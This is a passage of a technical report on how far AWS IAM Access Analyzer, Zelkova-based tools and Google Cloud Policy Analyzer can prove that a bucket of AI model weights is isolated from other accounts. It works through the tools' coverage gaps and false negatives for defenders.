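Good test cases were hard to produce. Random policies and requests are rarely related, so AWS would deny nearly all the requests for the same reason. Tools that derive test inputs from a program's code could not handle the complicated structure of policies. The researchers therefore varied only the policies' outcomes and ignored their wording. Each policy in a case could allow the request, deny it implicitly or deny it explicitly. Five types of policy give 3⁵ = 243 combinations before varying the kind of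 principal. The full set had about 1,500 cases.

The model and the engine agreed on all of them. The program based on the documentation differed in two situations, and AWS has since changed the documentation. One situation involved `NotPrincipal`, an element that applies a statement to everyone except the principals it lists. An administrator might well use it to deny everyone but `loader` access to a bucket of model weights. The documentation had not fully explained how `NotPrincipal` interacts with permissions boundaries, and now warns against using the element to deny access when users or roles have a boundary.

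The 1,500 cases are good evidence that the model combines outcomes correctly, but almost no evidence that each outcome is right. A case in which "the bucket policy allows the request" tests only one such policy, out of countless possible ones. If Zelkova misinterpreted an unusual wildcard or condition, the cases would probably not reveal it. Barnett and colleagues accept this limitation because Zelkova has been in production for over seven years and AWS has tested it heavily. They also replayed 3,819 requests from an internal security tool that had used its own method of combining policies, and the results matched every time. But that tool also relied on Zelkova, so any error in interpreting a single policy would have affected both results.

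Amazon's work on the engine itself shows how easy such mistakes are to miss. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe a four-year project to replace the engine with a new version that Amazon could prove correct. Although they had the old engine's code, tests with generated inputs found 13 differences between that engine and an early version of their specification. When they later ran both engines side by side on live traffic, they found seven more mismatches, all due to details that the specification had missed or got wrong. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ live decisions before replacing it in 2024. These results don't show an error in Zelkova, which is a separate translation of the policy language. But they do show that careful laboratory tests can miss differences that appear in live traffic, and Barnett and colleagues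 compared their model with the engine only on generated cases.

People outside Amazon cannot repeat the comparison, because the engine's code is closed. The paper also leaves out the details of how the tool turns its programs into formulas for the solver.

The combined analysis is fast enough for routine use. On a million randomly chosen requests, the median time was 182 milliseconds, and 99% finished within 349 milliseconds. At the median speed, AWS could check a thousand roles against one bucket in about three minutes. On the 3,819 requests from the security tool, the new method took about 100 milliseconds longer on average than the old one, which used shortcuts specific to its task. The security team switched anyway, because the speed was similar enough and the conformance test made the team confident that the new tool follows AWS's logic. The switch also let the team check resource-based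 policies.

That team uses it to list every principal whose policies allow access to Amazon's most sensitive stored data, such as payment and health records. A developer needs almost the same list for model weights, at least for direct access. However, Barnett and colleagues describe the tool as an internal service, and in 2025 they were still building versions for customers. A developer can get a similar analysis from the internal access findings in IAM Access Analyzer, or try to do without AWS's model.

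### Can outsiders rebuild the model?

At least three groups have built their own tools. Stedi's system, which Jeon and colleagues describe, and the open-source library *IAMSpy* both use the Z3 solver. IAMSpy works offline, so security testers can analyze an environment without querying AWS (Jones, 2022, *Mapping cloud permissions at scale*). Cloud Copilot's *iam-lens*, a newer open-source tool, simulates requests against an organization's policies after a separate tool, iam-collect, downloads them.

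| Tool | Policies it handles | Handles conditions | Comparison with AWS that its authors report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stedi's system (2023) | identity-based policies of roles | no | none |
| IAMSpy | identity-based and resource-based policies, permissions boundaries | yes | none |
| iam-lens | the same, plus SCPs and RCPs | yes | thanks to one named tester, but no results |

Stedi's system has the most serious gap, because it cannot detect a bucket policy that grants access to another account. Jeon and colleagues knew this and expected no difficulty adding resource-based policies. Case C suggests the work is harder than they expected, because a straightforward extension would have missed delegation.

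The system also compares a role with a set of permissions and labels the role "allowed" if it has all of them, "prohibited" if it has none, and "inconclusive" if it has only some. In one check for reading and writing files, a role was labeled inconclusive because it could read but not write. Such a role could read model weights, so a developer would have to treat "inconclusive" as access. The median check on 1,000 generated policies took 58 milliseconds, but the slowest took nearly 13 seconds, and the researchers had seen others take a minute or more.

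IAMSpy evaluates the policies on both sides of a cross-account request. In *IAMGraph*, Kallio used it to find which principals can actually assume a role when the role's trust policy names a whole account. By default, IAMSpy looks for any conditions under which a request would succeed. This suits a test of isolation because isolation has to hold in every context. A user can instead specify the exact conditions, but then a "no" applies only to those conditions.

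According to its documentation, IAMSpy is a work in progress and doesn't support every feature of AWS's policies. The documentation describes no way to load SCPs or RCPs, but leaving them out should lead only to false positives. It also warns that the standard download of an account's permissions may omit the text of some permissions boundaries. IAMSpy will report too much access if it treats a missing boundary as no limit, or too little if it treats it as an empty policy.

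iam-lens handles the most types of policy, but it works differently from the other two. It tries principals one at a time and doesn't use a solver to cover every possible request, so its answer depends on which accounts the user has downloaded. In an example from Kerber (2025), in *Test S3 ABAC locally with iam-lens*, the tool runs 42 simulations for one bucket and lists the principals that can use it. The output has fields for accounts and principals that the tool could not find, and these are empty. Yet another field states that the tool has not checked all accounts. Anyone using the list as evidence of isolation would have to notice that field. Cloud Copilot's *IAM Simulate*, which documents the companion program that evaluates requests, lists support for anonymous requests as still to come. That is a serious omission for a bucket that might be open to the public.

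An outside model also has to be updated when AWS changes how policies work. In November 2025, AWS began letting policies grant access to storage buckets based on the buckets' tags. Kerber gives the example of a role whose policy lets it read any bucket tagged `Accounting`. The policy has no effect on a bucket until an administrator turns the feature on for that bucket. The role can then read the bucket, even though nobody has edited a policy. iam-lens supported the change by December 10, but a model that had not been updated would have missed the new access.

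Outsiders can test their models against AWS's engine even though its code is closed. Anyone can open two AWS accounts, attach policies and send real requests, and the method Barnett and colleagues used for their 1,500 cases is simple enough to copy. But outsiders cannot tell whether their cases reach every part of the engine's code, because they cannot see it.

Another option is AWS's own policy simulator, which predicts decisions without sending real requests. AWS extended it in July 2026, and Akaike tested it on two roles with the same identity-based policy and a bucket in another account that admitted only the first role. The simulator correctly predicted that the first role would be allowed and the second refused, and it correctly identified the bucket policy as the reason. This works only through the programming interface. The simulator's web page has no field for the account that owns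 the bucket, so it treats another account's bucket as if it were in the same account and reports that the request is allowed.

The simulator is only a partial check, even through the programming interface. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* says that the simulator doesn't support RCPs and that its results can differ from live behaviour in some advanced configurations, including chains of role assumptions. The page recommends checking against the live environment afterwards. AWS's *How to simulate policies* adds that the simulator doesn't support resource-based policies for roles, although Akaike's test did simulate them.

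For the three example accounts, a developer could download all the policies and use iam-lens to find who can read `model-weights`. With the normal bucket policy, the query should return `loader`. With the faulty variant, it should also return every role in TRAINING and CORPORATE whose own policy allows the read. A second query for who can assume `loader` should return `build`. Neither query would return `engineer`, because it doesn't reach `build` by assuming a role.

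## What does a clean IAM Access Analyzer report establish?

AWS customers can run Zelkova on their own accounts through IAM Access Analyzer. An administrator creates an analyzer, chooses its zone of trust, and gets a list of findings, each describing one grant of access. External findings concern principals outside the zone of trust, and internal findings, added in June 2025 (AWS, 2025), concern users and roles inside it. An empty list of external findings can prove a good deal about WEIGHTS only if the zone of trust is WEIGHTS itself. If the zone is the whole organization, the list is empty for both the normal example and the faulty variant.

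### External findings

An external analyzer checks every supported resource in its zone of trust, so nobody has to specify where the weights are. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists fifteen resource types. Those most relevant to model weights are storage buckets, roles, encryption keys, disk snapshots, shared file systems (EFS) and container images. For a bucket, the analyzer reads the bucket policy, the access control list, and the separate policy on each access point (an additional entrance to the bucket). For a role, it reads the trust policy. Disk snapshots have no policy, so the analyzer reads the list of accounts the owner has shared them with.

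The analyzer then sends Zelkova increasingly specific queries, using the stratified method described earlier. Each finding lists the resource, the outside principal, the actions that principal may perform, and any conditions. Findings cover more than read access, so an outsider who could only change the access control list of `model-weights` should also appear.

A finding means that an outsider could use a resource, not that anyone has, because the analyzer doesn't examine access logs. It also doesn't check what is inside the outside account, so it reports a bucket policy that grants access to an account even if that account has no users or roles. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* gives two reasons for this: the other account's owner has a right to privacy, and customers should know about potential access even when nobody can use it yet.

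### Internal findings

For internal findings, an administrator selects resources, and the analyzer lists the users and roles in the zone of trust that can access them. It combines the resource-based and identity-based policies with SCPs, RCPs and permissions boundaries, which is close to the combined analysis that Barnett and colleagues describe. One sentence in AWS's list of supported resources instead states that both kinds of analyzer read only resource-based policies. That sentence is probably left over from before 2025, since AWS describes the wider set of policies everywhere else.

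According to AWS's *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria*, internal analyzers support only six types of resource: two kinds of storage bucket, two kinds of database snapshot, and the tables and streams of the database service DynamoDB. An administrator can select a whole bucket but not a folder or file within it. External findings are free, while AWS charges for internal findings by the number of resources monitored.

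The zone of trust affects which principals an internal analyzer considers. In its launch post for the feature, AWS says that an analyzer for an organization evaluates every user and role in the organization, while one for an account evaluates only those in that account. An internal analyzer for WEIGHTS therefore cannot report an outsider's access.

Internal findings also leave out some principals. AWS's *InternalAccessDetails*, the reference page for the contents of these findings, lists only two principal types, user and role. An account's root user apparently cannot appear in a finding, even though a bucket policy can grant it access.

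A working internal analyzer should never give an empty report on `model-weights`, because `loader` has to be able to read the bucket. The correct report lists only `loader`. If `loader` is missing, the analysis has probably failed.

### How the zone of trust changes the result

The table shows what each analyzer should report for the three example accounts, given AWS's descriptions.

| Analyzer | Zone of trust | Normal example | Added by the faulty variant |
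|---|---|---|---|
| External | organization | nothing | nothing |
| External | WEIGHTS | `build` can assume `loader` | any principal in `o-lab` can read `model-weights` |
| Internal | organization | `loader` can read `model-weights` | every other user and role in WEIGHTS, and those in other accounts whose own policies allow the read |
| Internal | WEIGHTS | `loader` can read `model-weights` | every other user and role in WEIGHTS |

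The organization-wide external analyzer misses the faulty statement because it counts every account in the organization as trusted. AWS gives almost the same case as an example of normal behaviour, in which a bucket in one member account grants access to a principal in another and the organization's analyzer generates no finding. This setting is sensible for a company that wants to know what it shares outside the organization, but for a developer that wants to keep its own corporate accounts away from the weights, every grant to those accounts is a false negative.

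When the zone of trust is WEIGHTS, the analyzer treats TRAINING and CORPORATE as outside accounts and reports the faulty statement. The finding describes a group, "any principal in `o-lab`", and gives the organization's ID as a condition. A reader who sees the company's own ID might easily approve it as harmless.

The internal analyzers also report the other users and roles in WEIGHTS, because an allow in the bucket policy is enough to grant access within a single account. Their access doesn't violate isolation, since they are insiders. Still, an administrator who wrote the faulty statement to help TRAINING probably didn't mean to open the bucket to all of them.

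AWS says that external and internal findings with the same zone of trust together give a comprehensive analysis of all possible access to a resource. This is roughly right for direct access by users and roles, but using the account as the zone can reveal a faulty grant that using the organization misses. If no role in TRAINING or CORPORATE currently has permission to read `model-weights`, and both analyzers use the organization as their zone, neither reports anything about those accounts, and the faulty statement remains in place. Once an administrator gives a role in TRAINING a broad storage policy, that role can read the weights. An external analyzer with the WEIGHTS account as its zone would have reported the grant before the role gained access.

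### Why the bucket's side is enough for direct reads

An external analyzer for WEIGHTS has no access to the identity-based policies in TRAINING, CORPORATE or any other company's account. It can still rule out direct reads from all of them, because AWS allows a cross-account read only if the policies in both accounts allow it. If the policies on the bucket don't allow access by any outside role or account, the request fails, whatever the requester's own policy allows.

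A clean report can rule out access by outside accounts only if the analyzer checks every setting through which the bucket's owner can grant it. The analyzer reads bucket policies, access control lists and access points, and it needs all three because each can grant access.

The argument doesn't apply to roles in WEIGHTS, because they don't need the bucket policy to grant them access. A clean bucket policy therefore doesn't protect against an outsider who gains use of one of those roles.

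### The finding on `loader`

In the normal example, the external analyzer for WEIGHTS reports nothing about `model-weights`, since only `loader` can access the bucket. But the analyzer also examines every role in the account, and `loader`'s trust policy lets `build`, a role in CORPORATE, assume it. The finding lists `loader` as the resource, `build` as the outside principal and `sts:AssumeRole` as the action. A sample finding on AWS's security blog has the same form, with an outside user called Alice who may assume a role.

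The weights don't appear in the finding, so an administrator has to know that `loader` can read them to see why it matters. An internal analyzer can help, because its list for `model-weights` includes the roles in WEIGHTS that have access to the bucket. An outside principal that can assume one of those roles has indirect access to the weights. Findings on other roles still need attention, because a role that can't read the weights today may be able to gain access by changing a policy or assuming another role.

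Because the analyzer covers all the roles in WEIGHTS, an empty report rules out more than the single step from `build` to `loader`. Suppose that an outsider could reach the weights through a chain of role assumptions

p₀ → p₁ → … → pₖ

where p₀ is outside WEIGHTS and pₖ reads the file. If pₖ is also outside, it reads the file directly, and the bucket has a finding. If pₖ is inside, then at some point in the chain an outside principal must assume a role in WEIGHTS. The trust policy of that role has to admit the outside principal, so the role has a finding. With no findings on either the bucket or the roles, no such chain exists, whatever its length.

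This argument only requires the analyzer to check every entrance to the account, without tracing any chains. That is a big advantage of choosing WEIGHTS as the zone of trust. An organization-wide zone lacks this advantage because the analyzer then ignores the crossing from CORPORATE into WEIGHTS.

The argument covers only role assumption. `engineer` gains the use of `build` by running code, so it would not appear in any finding. This omission doesn't matter here, because the code running as `build` must still assume `loader`, and the analyzer reports that step. It would matter if an outsider could run code directly on a machine in WEIGHTS.

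### Do internal findings follow chains of roles?

AWS does not document whether internal findings trace chains of role assumption. If they do, an organization-wide internal analyzer on `model-weights` would list `build` as well as `loader`.

AWS says that an internal analyzer reports a "possible access path" between a principal and a resource, and that it can identify "complex access paths". This wording suggests that the analyzer follows chains in which a principal takes on another identity. However, AWS explains complex paths as cases in which a principal gains access through a combination of identity-based and resource-based policies. That describes several policies applying to one principal, as in the analysis by Barnett and colleagues, not a chain. AWS uses "access paths" just as loosely in *Amazon IAM Access Analyzer now supports organization-wide analyzers* (2026), where it promises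 "all possible access paths allowed by a resource policy", even though a single resource policy cannot describe a chain.

The format of the findings also suggests that the analyzer does not follow chains of roles. A finding has fields for one principal, the account that owns it, the allowed actions, the conditions and the effect of organization-level policies, but none for an intermediate role. An internal analyzer can monitor six types of resource, and roles are not among them, so an administrator cannot use it to find out who may assume `loader`. None of this is conclusive, because the analyzer could follow a chain and report only the principal at its start. AWS's *Document history for IAM* lists no change to internal analyzers between their launch and May 2026 that would show whether they follow chains.

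A developer can test this with an empty bucket, two roles set up like `build` and `loader`, and an organization-wide internal analyzer. If `build` appears in the findings, the analyzer followed at least that one step. Until someone has run this test, it is safer to assume that internal findings cover only direct access.

### Access that can be missing from the report

AWS documents several limits that can produce false negatives. AWS divides its cloud into geographic regions, and the simplest limit is that an external analyzer checks only resources in the region where the administrator created it. If a developer keeps a copy of the weights in a second region without an analyzer, the report stays clean even when that copy is open to the public. Roles are an exception because they belong to no region, and a finding on a role appears in every region that has an analyzer.

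Many AWS services act under their own principals, called service principals, and a bucket policy can admit one so that, for example, a backup service can copy files. Access Analyzer does not report findings for these principals. This keeps the list of findings short, since such grants are very common and most are harmless. But some services act for many customers at once. If a policy admits such a service without restricting which account it acts for, an outsider may be able to use the service to fetch the files, and the report would not show it. A developer therefore has to check its bucket policies and trust policies for service principals by hand or with a script.

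The analyzer can also miss access that comes through a type of resource it doesn't support. S3 Access Grants is the most important example for model weights, because its purpose is to let people read files in S3. AWS's *S3 Access Grants cross-account access* describes the setup. An administrator of the account that holds the data creates an Access Grants instance and attaches a resource-based policy that admits a second account. The second account's administrator gives a role there permission to call the instance. The first administrator then creates a grant for that role, covering a bucket, a folder or a single file. The role can now request temporary credentials from the instance and use them to read the data.

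None of these steps adds the second account to the bucket policy. The Access Grants instance has a policy that names the account, but these instances are not among the fifteen supported types. AWS's summary of the S3 permissions it gives the analyzer's role also mentions buckets and access points but not Access Grants. So an outsider could probably read `model-weights` through a grant while the external analyzer for WEIGHTS reported nothing. Developers can check for this by retrieving the policy of the Access Grants instance in each region where they store weights.

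The analyzer has a narrower gap in its coverage of Lambda, a service that runs small programs called functions. It checks the policy on a function but does not report access granted by policies on a particular version of the function or on an alias, which is a name that points to a version. A function in WEIGHTS might run as `loader` and return parts of files to whoever calls it. If the policy on an alias let a role in TRAINING call the function, that role could obtain the weights piece by piece without the analyzer reporting a finding.

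An organization's management account may also be able to gain access to WEIGHTS. AWS lets customers manage the root users of member accounts centrally, including by enabling password recovery for a member account whose root user has no credentials. Whoever recovers the password for WEIGHTS can sign in as its root user. This access does not depend on any role's trust policy, so an analyzer that checks trust policies will not report it.

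Internal analyzers miss more because they don't cover disk snapshots or EFS file systems. A training job may copy the weights from the bucket to a disk, and someone may later share a snapshot of that disk with TRAINING. An internal analyzer can't report this, and an organization-wide external analyzer won't, because TRAINING is inside its zone. A developer that uses the organization as the zone for both kinds of analyzer therefore has no coverage of snapshots shared between its own accounts. An external analyzer for WEIGHTS does report them.

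Internal analysis omits encryption keys, but this gap is less serious. An outsider with permission to use a key can do little with it unless they can also fetch the encrypted files, and the internal findings on the bucket show who in the organization can fetch them. AWS doesn't say whether an internal analyzer checks the key's policy when it analyzes an encrypted bucket. If the analyzer doesn't check it, the findings will include false positives, because some of the listed principals can fetch the files but cannot decrypt them.

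According to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer internal access analyzer*, the service also cannot generate internal findings for an organization with more than 70,000 users and roles. An organization that grows past this limit risks false negatives for every resource it monitors. AWS's list of error messages includes none for this case, so the failure may look like a clean result, though the absence of `loader` from the findings would reveal it.

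### False positives and errors

AWS chose to have the analyzer generate a finding whenever it cannot fully determine whether a statement admits an outsider. The analyzer also considers only certain conditions, mostly those that an outside user cannot directly influence. If a statement admits outsiders under some other condition, the analyzer may report access that the condition would prevent. Reviewing these extra findings takes the administrator some time, but over-reporting makes an empty report better evidence that no outsider has access.

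Cross-account access points can also lead to false positives. A bucket owner can delegate access to an access point in another account, and the analyzer doesn't examine that access point's policy because it is in the other account. The analyzer does report the delegation, so with WEIGHTS as the zone of trust, the developer learns that this route to the bucket exists. AWS says that the finding is "public" if Block Public Access is off and "cross-account" if it is on. The access point's policy might not allow anyone to use it, in which case the finding overstates the access. Under an organization-wide zone, an access point in another member account may produce no finding at all, because the analyzer treats sharing within the zone as safe.

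Organization-level policies can also cause false positives. According to AWS, when the zone for internal findings is an account, the analyzer records that an SCP or RCP exists but leaves it out of the calculation, so a finding lists an action as allowed even if an RCP blocks it. When the zone is the organization, the analyzer applies both kinds of policy. An external finding shows whether an RCP affects the resource, and AWS refers readers to the organization's administrator for the details.

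The analyzer can check an encryption key for external access only if it has permission to read the key's policy, and a strict key policy may deny that permission. AWS gives the example of a key whose only policy statement grants access to a role called `Admin`. The analyzer then generates an error finding marked "access denied", which identifies the key but no principal. Developers with strict key policies are especially likely to see this error. They can fix it by adding a statement that lets the analyzer's role read the key's description, policy and grants. The role doesn't need permission to decrypt.

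An error finding means the analyzer could not complete the analysis, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*. It is neither a false positive nor a false negative, and becomes a false negative only when someone ignores it, which is easy to do in a script that counts only findings with a named outside principal. AWS also marks earlier findings as resolved when a change leads to an error, so if the analyzer loses permission to read a resource, a real finding can disappear from the active list at the same moment.

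For internal findings, the analyzer returns an error when more than 3,000 principals have access to one resource. At a large company, a mistake like the faulty variant could give that many principals access, and the administrator would get a single error instead of a list of names. The error is a good reason to suspect that the bucket is far too open.

### An empty list can be a list of approvals

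AWS advises administrators to work through their findings until none are active. They can do this by removing the access or by archiving the finding, which takes it off the default list but leaves the access in place. Under this routine, "zero active findings" means someone has removed or approved each reported access. If an administrator decided that `build` is supposed to assume `loader` and archived the finding, the report for the normal example would look clean.

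Archive rules archive new findings automatically. AWS suggests creating one for a bucket to which an administrator regularly grants access. On `model-weights`, such a rule would hide findings about every future reader as well as the approved ones. The analyzer must also be running. If the organization removes the account that manages its analyzers from that role, the organization-wide analyzers are disabled and stop updating their findings.

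A script can also return an empty list because it calls the wrong API operation. Internal access findings are available only through `ListFindingsV2`, so a script that calls a different operation will find none, whatever the policies allow.

### The best configuration for the example

An external analyzer with WEIGHTS as its zone of trust fits the property best, and the developer needs one in every region where the account has resources. Each analyzer should have no archive rules and should have permission to read the policy of every key in WEIGHTS in its region. The developer should count active, archived and error findings together.

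An internal analyzer on `model-weights`, with the organization as its zone, is also useful because it shows which roles in WEIGHTS an attacker would want to assume and gives a second check on readers in TRAINING and CORPORATE. AWS's instructions are unclear for weights in several regions. AWS requires an internal analyzer in each region but allows only one organization-level internal analyzer per organization. The limit may apply to each region separately, though AWS doesn't say so.

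The normal example fails this test because of the finding on `loader`. To make it pass, the developer would have to remove `build` from the trust policy, for instance by having a machine in WEIGHTS use `loader` and fetch its own software. The report would then be empty. But if the machine fetched its software from the build service in CORPORATE, `engineer` could still edit that software and use it to read the weights.

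Write p →ᵣ q when p can assume the role q. For the resources and settings that the analyzer covers, an empty external report then supports

∀ p ∉ D, ∀ o ∈ O, ∀ c : ¬ read(p, o, c)

∀ p ∉ D, ∀ q ∈ D : ¬ (p →ᵣ q)

A clean report means that, at the time of the last scan, no policy or sharing setting that the analyzer reads allowed a principal from another account to read the weights directly or to assume any role in WEIGHTS. This applies only to regions with an analyzer. It does not cover AWS service principals, access through S3 Access Grants or Lambda aliases, or any way of gaining use of an identity other than role assumption.

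## What can Policy Analyzer establish on Google Cloud?

On Google Cloud, a developer can use Policy Analyzer to check who has access to model weights. The developer specifies a resource and a permission, and the tool lists the principals that have that permission on the resource. Unlike IAM Access Analyzer, Policy Analyzer has no zone of trust, so it doesn't separate insiders from outsiders. The developer has to do that by reading the list, using a definition of "outsider" that fits Google Cloud.

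### Who is outside a project?

The designated account is now a project, but people who use a project don't belong to it. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot IAM permissions* explains that a service account belongs to the organization containing the project where someone created it. A person's Google account belongs to the organization linked to their Google Workspace domain (Workspace is Google's service for company accounts). The developer therefore has to write out the set D of permitted readers:

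D = {service accounts created in WEIGHTS} ∪ {people on an approved list}

The definition of isolation stays the same with this D. If only programs read the weights, the approved list can be empty, which makes the property easier to check.

On Google Cloud, a role is a named set of permissions, not an identity. An allow policy contains role bindings, which each give a role to some principals. Service accounts do what roles do on AWS. A principal with the right permission can impersonate a service account, that is, obtain credentials for it and act as it. Each service account has its own allow policy, which works much like an AWS trust policy.

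In the Google Cloud version of the example, WEIGHTS, TRAINING and CORPORATE are three projects in one organization. `loader` is a service account in WEIGHTS that can read the bucket `model-weights`. `build` is a service account in CORPORATE that can impersonate `loader`. `engineer` is a person who can run code as `build` and isn't on the approved list.

### One grant above the bucket is enough

In Google Cloud's resource hierarchy, an organization contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain resources such as buckets. A role granted on an organization, folder, or project also applies to everything inside it, so a tool has to combine the allow policies at every level to find who can read a bucket.

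Google Cloud has three other types of policy. A deny policy, attached to a project, folder or organization, overrides any allow. A principal access boundary (PAB) policy limits which resources a set of principals can use at all. Access policies can grant or deny access, but so far only to resources of Eventarc, a service that passes event notifications between programs. For a bucket in a project inside one folder, the rule is

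allowed = PAB ∧ ¬Deny ∧ (A_bucket ∨ A_project ∨ A_folder ∨ A_organization)

Each A is true if the allow policy at that level grants the principal the permission. PAB is true if no boundary policy excludes the bucket, and Deny is true if a deny policy blocks the permission.

On Google Cloud, a single role binding at any level above the bucket can give read access to a service account from another project or to a stranger's Google account. The requester's side doesn't have to grant anything, whereas a cross-account read on AWS needs an allow from both accounts. An administrator who doesn't know `model-weights` exists could expose it by granting an outside account a storage role on the whole organization.

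### A query for the weights bucket

This command searches for everyone who can read files in the bucket:

```
gcloud asset analyze-iam-policy --organization=123456789012 \
    --full-resource-name=//storage.googleapis.com/model-weights \
    --permissions='storage.objects.get' \
    --expand-groups \
    --analyze-service-account-impersonation
```

The first line sets the scope, the part of the hierarchy whose allow policies the tool reads. The next two specify the bucket and the permission. Group expansion lists the members of any group that has access, and the last option adds principals that can impersonate a service account with access. Google Cloud offers the impersonation option only through the command line and the API, not on the web page.

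The scope makes a large difference. Suppose an administrator gives a group called `research` permission to read stored files across the whole organization, which is the nearest Google Cloud equivalent of the faulty variant.

| Scope | Allow policies that the query reads | Normal example | Added by the grant to `research` |
|---|---|---|---|
| project WEIGHTS | those of the bucket, `loader` and WEIGHTS | `loader`, and `build` by impersonation | nothing |
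| organization | the same, plus those of any folders above WEIGHTS and of the organization | `loader`, and `build` by impersonation | `research` and its members |

A query scoped to the project misses the new grant, because the grant is in a policy above WEIGHTS. *Detect Transitive Access To Sensitive Google Cloud Resources* (Dhull, 2023) lists the widely used Editor and Owner roles among those that let a principal act as a service account. Someone with the Editor role on a folder containing all three projects could therefore impersonate `loader`, and a project-level query would not show this access either.

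The wider query requires permission to analyze policies for the whole organization. A security team that has this permission only for WEIGHTS can't run it, even if the team is responsible for the weights.

AI agents have the same problem. Google Cloud's *Policy Intelligence release notes* record that a server that lets agents call Policy Analyzer became generally available on September 1, 2026. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the server's tool accepts only a project as its scope and leaves impersonation analysis off by default. An agent using this tool to check `model-weights` can report no problem even though the whole `research` group has access.

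Someone who can't read the bucket may still be able to change its allow policy and grant themselves access. A query can list several permissions and will find anyone who has at least one of them, so the developer should add `storage.buckets.setIamPolicy`. People who can edit the allow policy of the project, a folder above it or the organization can also grant themselves access, and finding them takes separate queries on those containers. These queries will normally find at least one organization administrator, who strictly speaking breaks isolation unless they are on the approved list.

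### How many impersonation steps does one query follow?

One query appears to follow a single step of impersonation. According to Google Cloud, Policy Analyzer finds the service accounts with the specified access, then runs one more query for each of them to find who can impersonate it. In the example, the first query finds `loader` and the second finds `build`. Because `build` has no access of its own to the bucket, the procedure doesn't include a third query to find who can impersonate `build`. The examples in Google's tool reference also stop at one step, although the reference gives no maximum.

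Dhull points out that chains can have any length, and her method for searching without Policy Analyzer repeats the search for each new service account it finds. Google evidently considers such chains a realistic threat. Google Cloud's *Privilege Escalation* describes an alert for unusual multistep delegation between service accounts to reach AI data, but the alert comes after someone has used the chain.

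Repeating the query for `build` might find `engineer`. If `engineer` can start a virtual machine that runs as `build`, an allow policy gives `engineer` the `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` permission, which the query can detect. If `engineer` instead edits a script that the build service runs, there may be no such permission to detect.

To check isolation, the developer can look for everyone who can impersonate a service account in WEIGHTS instead of following chains of impersonation, as with an external analyzer on AWS. The developer should set the project WEIGHTS as the query's resource, keep the organization as its scope, and search for the impersonation permissions. Google Cloud says that with resource expansion on, the results include everyone who has the permission on the project or on anything inside it. The query therefore finds where any chain of impersonations enters WEIGHTS, even if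 the chain first reaches a harmless-looking service account that can in turn impersonate `loader`.

Policy Analyzer's impersonation option checks for six permissions, which don't cover every way to gain a service account's access. Dhull notes that they leave out `iam.serviceAccounts.setIamPolicy`, which lets a principal edit a service account's allow policy and grant itself one of the six. They also leave out `iam.serviceAccountKeys.create`, which lets a principal create a key for the account. A developer can add both permissions to the query for WEIGHTS.

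Existing keys are harder to deal with because, as Dhull explains, anyone who holds a service account's key can sign in as that account without any permission on it. If someone in CORPORATE has an old key for `loader`, no query about allow policies will reveal it. The simplest protection is to have no keys for service accounts in WEIGHTS.

### Limits that overstate access

Policy Analyzer reads allow policies but not deny policies or PAB policies, so it reports some access that Google Cloud would refuse. If the developer responded to the `research` grant by attaching a deny policy to WEIGHTS, the group would still appear in the results. Policy Analyzer also ignores public access prevention, a setting that blocks grants to the general public.

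These are all false positives, so they don't weaken a clean result, but they make one harder to get. The developer may need to keep the organization-wide grant for other buckets, and would then have to explain the same false positive after every query.

Policy Analyzer also tends to over-report access when a role binding has a condition. It can evaluate some conditions on resource attributes, and conditions on the date or time if the query specifies a time. It keeps the binding if the condition is true and drops it if the condition is false. If it can't evaluate the condition, it keeps the binding and marks it `CONDITIONAL`. A developer checking for isolation should count `CONDITIONAL` as access until someone shows that no outsider can meet the condition.

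Some impersonation results may overstate access too. A principal with `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` on `loader` usually needs another permission, such as one to start a virtual machine, before it can run anything as `loader`. Google Cloud therefore says that such a principal "potentially has access".

### Limits that hide access

The most serious gap for model weights is that Policy Analyzer doesn't read Cloud Storage access control lists. These older lists can grant access to a bucket or a single file, independently of allow policies. If a list gave an outside Google account access to one weights file, the query would not report it. Uniform bucket-level access turns the lists off for a bucket, so a developer should check that this setting is on for `model-weights` before relying on any result from Policy Analyzer.

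Specifying a time in the query can also hide access. Suppose a role binding lets `build` read the weights only at night. A query for noon would omit the binding because its condition is false then. Isolation has to hold at all times, so the query should not specify a time. It is less clear whether a query that names only the bucket will return a binding whose condition names files inside it. Policy Analyzer could wrongly omit the binding if it checks the condition against the bucket's own name. A developer that uses such conditions can test this on an empty bucket.

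When Policy Analyzer expands a group, it lists at most 1,000 members, so the list may be incomplete for a large group. The group itself still appears, so a careful reader will know that some members could be missing. The person running the query also needs permission to read groups in Google Workspace, according to Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies*. The cap could matter more for impersonation, because groups can contain service accounts and the tool probably won't search for who can impersonate an account it never lists. It is safer to grant access to the weights only to individual principals, especially because anyone who manages a group's membership can add a reader without editing an allow policy.

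A query can also run out of time. On the web page, Policy Analyzer stops after one minute and shows partial results with a banner marking them as incomplete. The API response includes a `fullyExplored` field and a list of errors that didn't stop the query. A script that only counts outside principals could report no outside access when the results are incomplete, so it should also check that `fullyExplored` is true and the error list is empty. Google recommends a separate long-running version for impersonation analysis, which it calls "a very expensive operation". That version also raises the limit on resource expansion from 1,000 to 100,000 resources, which helps with the query for all of WEIGHTS.

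The results may also be slightly out of date. Google Cloud promises only "best-effort data freshness", which means that almost all policy changes show up within minutes but the latest ones may be missing. An outsider could therefore have access briefly before it appears in query results. Google Cloud's *Understanding allow policies* also says that changes to access take time to spread through the system, so a former reader may keep access briefly after an administrator deletes the binding.

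Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs in containers, has its own access rules, and Policy Analyzer doesn't read those either. Someone those rules allow to start a container in WEIGHTS might be able to run it as `loader`. Access policies could become another gap in Policy Analyzer's coverage if Google extends them from Eventarc to storage. In *What's new in IAM*, Hemrajani announces new access policies that will control AI agents' access to tools and resources.

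### What Policy Troubleshooter adds

A second tool, Policy Troubleshooter, can resolve some of the false positives. For one principal, one resource and one permission, it checks allow, deny and PAB policies, then reports whether the principal has access and which policies are responsible. If a deny policy on WEIGHTS blocks the `research` group, the developer can check a member of the group to confirm that the policy works. On the command line, the developer has to use the beta command because the standard one leaves out PAB policies.

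Policy Troubleshooter can't show that every outsider lacks access. It checks one principal at a time, and there is no complete list of outsiders to check because anyone can create a Google account. It also doesn't accept groups, domains, or most identities that sign in through another company's login system.

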